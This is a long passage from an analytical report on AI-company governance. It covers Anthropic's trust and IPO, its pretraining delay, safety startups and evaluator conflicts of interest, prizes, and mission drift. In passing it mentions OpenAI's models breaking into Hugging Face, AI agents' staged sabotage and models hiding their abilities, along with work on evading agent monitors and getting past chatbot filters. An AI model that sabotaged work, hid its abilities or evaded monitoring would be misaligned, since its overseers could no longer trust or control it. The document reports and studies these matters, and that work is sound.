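The trustees would have to act quickly, because the model might already be on sale by the time they had replaced anybody. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain major decisions, but it is unclear whether these include product launches. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

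If the launch is still some months away and the three directors elected by the trust agree with the trustees, the result depends on the seventh director.

| The seventh director | Votes to stop the launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trustees | 4 of 7 | The board can halt the launch |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 of 7 | The launch goes ahead |
| Has left, and nobody has filled the seat | 3 of 6 | The board is tied, so the managers can carry on |

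Once the dispute has started, neither side can change the seventh director without the other. The trustees can't remove a director who votes with the founders, because the nominating committee can refuse. The founders can't bring in an ally, because the trust has to nominate the candidate. So the two sides largely settle such disputes in advance, when they agree on who will take the seat. They will probably choose someone neither side finds alarming, who may hesitate to overrule the company's managers on a technical question.

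A tie also favours the founders, because the trustees need four votes to stop a launch that the managers may already have permission to make. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in the Associated Press report, points out that the trustees cannot control everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

Winning the vote might not be enough for the trustees, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023 when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders could make a similar threat, and its largest business partners have the computing power to take them in. But a founder who resigned would lose their vote in Founder LLC, and the value of their remaining shares would probably collapse. The founders could do more harm by leaving than Altman could have done to OpenAI's board, because there are seven of them, but they would also lose far more than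 he would have.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. The Tech Portal reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Six technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The first trade was at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

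Anthropic needed the money for computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

About $70 billion of the commitments is due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and the private sale would bring that to roughly $239 billion before fees and later spending. That would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, even without counting revenue, as long as other costs didn't use up the money. This gives its directors some freedom to delay a product now. But the cash covers only about a quarter of the commitments, so over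 the longer term Anthropic has to grow very fast or raise more money from investors.

The listing adds pressure from investors even though they have few votes. If they think Anthropic is too cautious, they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new ones. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Weiss's warning about corporate investors applies to them too. Google also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

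The listing also changes the pressure from staff. Before it, employees could only estimate what their shares were worth. Now they can look up the price, and those who aren't founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. Most existing shareholders must keep their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. Employees who have just become rich may find it easier to leave over a matter of principle. They may also resent a board that halves their savings by holding back a product.

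Anthropic faces little takeover pressure. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warned investors its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, an offer to buy up its shares, or an attempt to remove directors. Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors felt legally bound to accept Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because the company is a public benefit corporation and its founders can defeat any sale that needs a general vote.

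The listing could help the mission in two ways. Gadinis expects investors to ask a lot of questions and Anthropic to answer them, partly to win their trust. The listing also makes it much easier to sue under the PBC law, because the stake shareholders need has fallen from 2 per cent of the stock ($22 billion at the offer price) to $2 million (about 24,000 shares). A group of worried investors could easily pool that much stock, though they would probably still lose the case.

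### The first delay

Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would start pretraining its next model in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if progress by January was not good enough.

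UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

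Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress, expect a much smaller effect, mainly because research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their median estimate that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

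These estimates don't contradict each other. Anthropic could lose six weeks to its competitors on one product and hardly change when the world gets a dangerous system, because the research that leads to one would continue at Anthropic and elsewhere. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over a growing share of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

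Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The registration statement had also disclosed in October that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining by more than a month.

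The earlier disclosure is better evidence that investors will tolerate some caution. Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks to its business, and investors still paid more than it had first asked. But its revenue had grown 47 per cent in a quarter, and investors may be less patient when growth slows. Anthropic had also released two new models ten days before the listing, so the delay did not hold up anything customers were waiting for.

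Outsiders can't check how real the delay is. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false claim in a registration statement carries legal risk. But it objects that Anthropic chose both dates and will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough.

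There is little sign that the trust influenced the delay. In his announcement, Amodei attributes the decision to "we", and the Associated Press report on WPXI's site does not mention the trustees. They may have had a say in private, since one of their tasks is to advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. But the founders wanted this delay, so the trust's first real test will come when the founders want to go ahead and the trustees don't.

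### How much depends on the founders

Critics think the trust is for show because Anthropic's founders control the company. The founders direct most of the general vote, choose three directors and can probably block changes to a fourth. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the current trustees must consult the chief executive about their successors. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust may be meant to protect the company's leaders from shareholders who object to giving up profit, rather than to constrain the leaders.

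The commenter may be right, but the founders' freedom to act is still worth something. Founders who care about safety may have to give way if they answer to ordinary shareholders, and Anthropic's founders do not have to. Anthropic has already given up money by choosing not to develop image and video generators, which would have sold well, so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026 had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

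Those decisions are evidence about the founders, but the trust is supposed to work even if the founders change their minds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that competition, such as from Chinese models that answer almost any question, might lead Anthropic to relax its safeguards. She also doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley, who sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, would ask the right questions about whether it is. An outside trust could correct this error, but only if its trustees are willing to disagree with people who know far more about AI than they do.

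The mission itself may also discourage the trustees from stopping anything. Anthropic's founders believe that it can influence the rest of the industry only if it stays among the leaders. In one LessWrong commenter's example, AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does, so Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. Trustees who accepted those figures could in good faith approve almost any launch that kept Anthropic in front. To object, they would need their own estimate of the danger, but most of what they know about it comes from Anthropic.

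Staff may put more pressure on the founders than the trustees do. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies often then take an interest in the practice. The same recruits could leave if Anthropic dropped that practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

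Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would also make the trustees' job easier, because a board that delayed a launch would be less likely to lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

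## Can safety work itself be sold to customers or paid for by results?

Testing other companies' models, monitoring AI agents and doing safety research need far less capital than building models, and many of the early organisations in this field were nonprofits funded by grants. Since 2024 some founders and funders have argued that companies should do more of this work, and several of the nonprofits have become companies.

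### The case for companies

Supporters of safety startups argue first that companies get quicker feedback from sales than researchers do from grants. Grant-funded researchers can work for years on a problem that nobody needs solved, as long as grantmakers like the idea, and if developers ignore the results, nobody may notice the failure. Supporters even count bankruptcy in the startups' favour, because other people can see it and learn from it.

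Selling safety work as a product also gets it used. A bank's managers are unlikely to read a paper about deceptive AI agents, but they have a budget for software that flags suspicious behaviour. Once such software is on the market, a government can require banks to use it.

Companies can also raise money faster. Luthien, a small group that makes safety tools for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), decided to change from a nonprofit to a PBC because grants came too slowly. It was still waiting for the American tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts, and the startup programme it joined in early 2026 accepted only for-profit companies. Apollo Research (2024), a British group that tests models for deception, reported that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time in its first 18 months as a nonprofit.

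Investors' money may also do more good than donors' money. A donor who cares about AI safety would probably have given the money to another safety group, whereas an ordinary investor might have put it into an unrelated business, such as a food delivery app. A safety company that attracts ordinary investors therefore adds to the total spent on safety.

A company gives up tax-deductible donations. A donor who pays tax at 37 per cent can give a charity $100 of earnings or keep $63 after tax, so Manifund calculates that deductibility makes a charity 59 per cent richer (100/63 = 1.59). But it thinks growth matters more. If becoming a company adds a 10 per cent chance of growing to ten times the size, the expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, a gain of 90 per cent. At a 6 per cent chance, however, the expected gain is 54 per cent and the tax deduction is worth more. The calculation also depends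 on ten times the size meaning ten times the good, which is true only if the company is still doing the same work at that size.

### Who would pay for which work

The most common reply is that customers give feedback about their own problems. A bank will pay for a tool that stops an AI agent from deleting its records. The bank has little reason to pay extra for a tool that also catches an agent copying itself to a computer abroad, if other people would suffer most of the damage. A startup that listens closely to the bank will get better at preventing the first kind of accident but may never learn whether it could prevent the second.

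How much this matters depends on the kind of work.

| Work | Who might pay | What they want from it | What they have little reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | AI developers, governments | Evidence that a model is safe to release | A damning report that the public can read |
| Security, including paid attacks that look for weaknesses | Developers, companies that use AI | Protection from leaks and fraud | Protection for people outside the company |
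| Monitoring AI agents | Companies whose staff use agents | Fewer expensive mistakes | Catching rare and deliberate sabotage |
| Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model | Developers, companies with their own models | Models that are easier to fix and improve | General knowledge that rivals can also use |
| Insurance | Companies that use AI | Cover for claims up to a limit | Cover for a catastrophe |
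| Basic research | Governments and donors | Published knowledge | Private buyers can read the results for free |
| Policy work and public advocacy | Donors | New laws or a better-informed public | It has no customers |

Insurance looks promising because insurers lose money when a client has an accident, which gives them a reason to check the client's safety. But an insurer whose policy pays up to $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion. For American nuclear power stations, private insurers cover accidents up to a limit, the whole industry shares the cost up to a second limit, and Congress decides what to do about anything more.

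Interpretability sells partly because it is useful for things other than safety. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, offers customers a platform for monitoring and improving their models. A tool that shows why a model makes mistakes will help a developer build a more capable model. Supporters of safety startups argue that developers spend so much on capabilities that a small company's contribution to them hardly matters.

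Manifund generally favours companies but thinks nonprofits are better suited to public advocacy and research for publication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches and campaigns on the danger of advanced AI, depends on donors. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that gifts from 350 donors fell short of MIRI's $6 million target and that MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January one donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

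Governments can also buy safety work or press developers to buy it. Britain's AI safety institute hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. OpenAI says its newest programme of outside assessments, announced in November 2026, supports promises it made under a White House agreement on superintelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer under such pressure will pay for as much testing as the agreement requires, which may be more than it would otherwise have bought but less than the public would want.

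Investors add another complication because they want growth. A tool for checking an agent's work can turn into a tool for getting more work out of the agent, which may sell better. A safety startup's most likely way to earn its investors a large return may be to sell itself to a leading AI developer, which gives it a reason to keep its discoveries secret until then. Some critics say that safety companies nearly always end up making things worse, but they have few examples besides Anthropic, and too few safety startups have grown large to show how often this happens.

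### Three organisations and their money

METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire do related work but get their money in different ways.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Measuring what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them | Testing whether models secretly pursue their own goals; a monitoring tool for coding agents | Interpretability tools |
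| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit project until January 2026, now a PBC | PBC |
| Main sources of money | Donations | Fees, investors and some donations | Investors and customers |
| Ties to AI developers | Free use of their models, but no money | Fees from companies it tests, but no investment from them | Anthropic is an investor |

The claim that safety nonprofits can't raise serious money is less convincing now than it was in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that split from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. Other nonprofits have also raised large sums, including FAR.AI, a research group that secured more than $30 million of commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million in a single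 round in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

Apollo converted because demand for its tests was growing and it doubted that a nonprofit could keep up. Apollo Research (2026) describes two precautions. An outside firm valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. The company also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, took the first of these seats. Mission directors have one vote in three now and will have two in six if the board grows to six, so the other directors can always outvote them, but they can object in board meetings with full knowledge of the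 company's plans.

Goodfire is already under pressure to sell itself. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were investigating how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. An outsider can't tell whether that means more useful to the world or worth more than $5 billion later. The refusal kept Goodfire's tools available to OpenAI's competitors.

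Elicit, a research assistant that came out of the nonprofit Ought, became a company in order to grow, as Apollo did. Its users can quickly tell whether it finds the papers they need, so it gets the feedback that supporters of startups want. Its sales are much weaker evidence of whether it makes AI safer. The same is true of Apollo's and Goodfire's sales. Neither company appears to have published its revenue, so it is also hard to tell how much they depend on customers rather than investors.

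### When the tested company pays the tester

An AI developer that hires an evaluator wants a credible report, and would usually like a favourable one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two reasons for external testing, to catch what its own staff have missed and to build trust in its safety work. A harsh report helps catch missed problems but may damage that trust.

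Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out how Apollo tries to deal with conflicts of interest. Apollo charges the companies it tests a market price and never accepts a fee that depends on the result. It refuses grants and investments from them, and bars employees from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among its backers, so Goodfire could not adopt the rule on investment without giving up Anthropic as an evaluation client.

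These rules don't remove an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract. Suppose each client pays $2 million a year and normally stays for five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing one client by 30 percentage points costs the evaluator an expected 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. Only a handful of companies build leading models, so a lost client is hard to replace.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. They studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from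 a central fund, and had someone repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory wrongly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. AI evaluators also publish under their own names and mostly chose the work because they worry about AI, so I would not expect anything like the 7 per cent figure.

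 A central fund would still be worth trying for AI. Developers could pay into it, and a public body could choose who tests whom.

METR goes further than Apollo and takes no money from AI companies or their employees. But it still depends on developers for access, because it makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models, and can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

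In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, another research group. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

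The terms vary a lot among the four organisations. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks makes it look more like a contractor. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises.

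OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. The dismissals may make other employees less frank with assessors. Still, assessors given access on a developer's terms have published criticism of its work. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit had found several new weaknesses in it.

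### Prizes and purchase commitments

Funders can put some of the pressure that customers provide on work that has no customers, by paying for results instead of plans. Prizes are the oldest way to do this. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent, offered prizes for ways to find out what a model knows when its answers may be misleading. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched later that year, was for tasks that larger language models do worse on than smaller ones, but its judges never awarded the $100,000 grand prize.

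Prizes work better when judges can check an answer immediately. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of filters on its chatbot and paid $55,000 to the people who succeeded. Judges can easily see whether someone has got past a filter, but it may take them years to find out whether a theory of alignment is right.

Most entrants for a prize earn nothing. A researcher with a 1 in 20 chance of winning $100,000 would win $5,000 on average, which would pay for perhaps two weeks of her time. Prizes therefore attract people with savings, spare time or an employer who pays them anyway.

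An advance purchase commitment offers a larger and more reliable reward. It is a binding promise to buy any product that meets a stated standard, at a stated price. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many small children in poor countries. Manufacturers received a bonus on early doses and in return agreed to supply later ones for no more than $3.50 each. By 2020 the programme had paid to vaccinate more than 150 million children, and the economist Michael Kremer, who helped to design it, and two colleagues estimated that it had saved about 700,000 lives. But rich countries already had vaccines against the disease, so the money mostly paid for factories, and the programme is weaker evidence that a promise can bring about a discovery.

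A group of governments could similarly promise $200 million for a monitoring tool that catches 99 per cent of AI agents' staged sabotage attempts with few false alarms. A startup could show its investors this promise instead of a list of customers. But developers would train the tool on staged attempts, and real ones might look quite different.

### An impact certificate, worked through

An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the good a project does. Investors pay for the project at the start in return for a share of the certificate, and a funder later buys the certificate at a price that depends on how well the project turned out. The investors take the risk, so the researcher doesn't have to work unpaid, as she would when competing for a prize.

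Suppose a researcher needs $100,000 to develop a test that detects models hiding their abilities. A foundation has promised that in three years it will buy certificates for useful safety work, at whatever it then thinks the work was worth. She sells investors 85 per cent of her certificate for $100,000 and keeps the rest.

| Result after three years | Chance | Foundation pays | Investors receive | Researcher receives |
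|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 70% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fairly useful | 20% | $300,000 | $255,000 | $45,000 |
| Excellent | 10% | $1,200,000 | $1,020,000 | $180,000 |
| Average | | $180,000 | $153,000 | $27,000 |

The investors usually lose everything, but on average their money grows by about 15 per cent a year, which may be enough to attract them. They also have a strong reason to judge the researcher's plan carefully because, unlike a grantmaker, they are risking their own money.

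The foundation pays $1.8 million on average for the certificates, whereas it could have funded ten such projects with $1 million of grants. The extra $800,000 is worth paying only if investors pick better projects than the foundation's staff would have.

Investors also have no financial reason to care whether a failed project does harm. Suppose the project has a further 10 per cent chance of publicising a dangerous technique and doing $5 million of damage. The expected harm of $500,000 is far more than the expected benefit of $180,000, but the price of a certificate can't fall below zero, so investors would lose the same $100,000 whether the project did nothing or did damage, and they would still fund it. The foundation can reduce the danger by refusing to pay for any project that looked reckless at the start, even one that turned out well, but this works only if investors believe it will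 keep to that rule.

### What the trials have shown

Trials of certificates have been small. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought some in 2015 from people who had already finished their projects. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander offered up to $20,000 on Manifund's site for certificates in forecasting projects that investors had backed. People were willing to take part, but $20,000 is too little to reward anyone for backing an expensive project that is unlikely to succeed, which certificates are supposed to encourage.

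Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has tried paying afterwards on a much larger scale. In a round that ended in January 2024, it gave 30 million of its tokens, then worth around $100 million, to 501 projects that had benefited its users. The voters who divided the money found it hard to judge what the work had been worth, because they had to compare hundreds of projects, many of which they knew little about. In the next round, Optimism asked them to vote on which measures of usefulness should count, and used those measures to set each project's share. It paid the projects directly, without investors, so it tested only the buyer's half of the idea.

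The best test of paying investors by results comes from outside AI. In 2010 investors began putting £5 million into helping people who had served short sentences at Peterborough prison in England. They would get their money back only if reoffending fell by at least 7.5 per cent. It fell by 9 per cent compared with similar prisoners elsewhere, and the investors earned about 3 per cent a year. The arrangement worked because courts record every conviction, which left no dispute about the result. A funder of AI safety could pay for some results in this way, such as the discovery of a new way past a filter, but there is no similar record of the accidents that safety work prevented.

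## Why do hybrids drift towards profit, and what slows the drift?

When safety conflicts with revenue, managers at an AI developer know roughly what caution will cost but can only guess what it will achieve, because prevented accidents leave no record. This weakens safety inside the company and is one cause of mission drift, which a vague mission makes worse.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, as Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. In January 2026 OpenAI announced personalised adverts. Adverts may tempt a company to exploit what people tell its chatbot, but they also pay for free access, so OpenAI can argue that they serve the mission. A promise never to carry adverts would have been much easier to enforce than the mission. Founders rarely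 make such specific promises, because they can't predict which ones they will need to break.

### Why concessions accumulate

A company that raises money in stages has to negotiate its safeguards repeatedly. If a safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each funding round, it has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven (0.9⁷). Investors can ask again in the next round for whatever they failed to get, but they have little reason to restore a safeguard once it has gone. Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025).

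Dependence on one partner can change a company even if its governing documents stay the same. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment gave it privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer the work, although it had no seat on the board at the time. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite" from that point on.

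Boards can drift too. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that directors may give more time to revenue than to the mission because the organisation needs money to survive. A nonprofit director who also sits on the company's board hears the commercial case at every meeting. At OpenAI the two boards have nearly the same members, and Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of them joined after Altman's return.

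A charitable parent can also make commercial deals easier to justify. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, Anthropic has no charitable parent, so it can't easily present a controversial contract as income for a charity. It has to defend the contract on its merits or lose the revenue.

Competition is the pressure towards profit that founders can do least about. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, find a peculiar logic in his account, in which a company may recognise the danger of moving too fast and still decide that it can't slow down because a competitor won't. Each company can then consider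 itself responsible even though the race as a whole is not.

### Shareholders and superstakeholders

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one version of this process "amoral drift". Suppose a buyer offers $110 a share for a company worth $100, and plans to recover the extra $10 by scrapping its pollution controls. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000. If the decision were hers alone, she would turn the money down to prevent the pollution. But she is one of many thousands of shareholders, so her refusal would almost certainly change nothing, and she sells. Others reason the same way, so the takeover succeeds.

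Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and scrap the pollution controls themselves before any buyer appears. Many also believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales suggest a founder who wants to prevent this should take power away from shareholders, for example through shares with extra votes or a board like a charitable foundation's.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Both were private, so they had no scattered shareholders who might sell them to a bad buyer. But both paid their staff and technology suppliers partly in shares. The paper calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have an owner's interest in profit and also supply something the company can't do without. If they are unhappy, they can stop the work, which an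 ordinary shareholder can't do.

In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Earlier, after the board dismissed Altman, outside investors had begun to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and had considered valuing their own at zero. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

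Startups pay staff in shares because they have little cash and banks won't lend to them. The editors think this makes staff more willing to take risks. Engineers who receive only a salary would prefer a stable employer, since they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and get nothing extra if it succeeds. Shares give them part of the gains. On this view, a hybrid that takes votes away from investors and gives shares to its staff has moved the profit motive to people with more power over the organisation.

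The argument fits November 2023 well, because the people who defeated OpenAI's board had no votes, but it fits the following year less well. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 on condition that OpenAI restructure were mostly supplying money, as ordinary shareholders do. The editors describe the threat from such shareholders as virtually nonexistent, which is an overstatement even for OpenAI.

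Staff with shares have also pushed against the drift. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of Coxon's warning. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff works, partly because companies fear employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit people.

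Shares may therefore matter most when the company's survival is in question. Delaying one model costs an employee a little of her wealth, and she may think the delay is right. In 2023 the board's decision threatened all of that wealth, and the directors gave staff no detailed reason to accept the loss. If this is correct, a board could count on staff with shares to support a delay, but not a decision that might close the company. The evidence is a handful of episodes at two companies.

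### Three companies under one market

In a study published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque examined whether legal form affects what AI companies do. She compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their practices. Google, an ordinary for-profit company, is the baseline. OpenAI also allows a comparison over time, because it went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company to a PBC. Anthropic brings the trust into the comparison.

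All three say they exist to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". The explanation is the cost of training and running models. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the announcement of the study, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), she predicts that stock market listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but give activist shareholders new ways to intervene.

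There is independent support for the idea that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have converged. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, named all three as companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their AI and now seek them. Safety practices also do not consistently follow from a company's legal form. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, but recommends that OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

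Three companies are too few to show that a hybrid structure makes no difference. Suppose an ordinary company sides with profit in 90 per cent of serious conflicts, and a hybrid structure cuts that to 60 per cent, which would be a large improvement. If one ordinary company and two hybrids each faced one conflict, all three would still side with profit about 32 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the structure did nothing, they would do so about 73 per cent of the time, which is only a little over twice as often. Looking at many decisions helps less than it might seem to, because the same few people make most of the decisions at each company.

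Competition may also hide the protective effect of an organisation's structure. Nonprofit hospitals behave more like for-profit ones where they have many for-profit neighbours, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete with one another. A structure that would have protected a mission in a less competitive industry could therefore look useless in AI. It would still be a poor safeguard for AI safety, but reducing the competitive pressure could make it work.

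Ordinary companies don't always drift towards profit either. Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* collects more than 600 cases in which companies, under many forms of ownership, put their values before short-term returns. Dick's Sporting Goods, a listed company, gave up $150 million of revenue when it stopped selling assault rifles after the Parkland school shooting. The collection includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. But the cases do suggest that Lévesque's claim about AI companies resolving "any tensions" in favour of money is too sweeping. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model for months is a counterexample from the study's own sample.

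### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind, a London laboratory, tried to become a hybrid after Google bought it in 2014. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, its founders spent years negotiating for more independence, and one idea was a legal structure like those used by nonprofits. They thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind's staff learned that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review their work.

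DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with because the company's owner was also its lender and main customer. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million and Google wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. Most of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Google's parent company. In 2023 Google merged it with another Google research group to form Google DeepMind. A founder who wants a protected structure has to get it before selling control, while buyers are still competing for the company.

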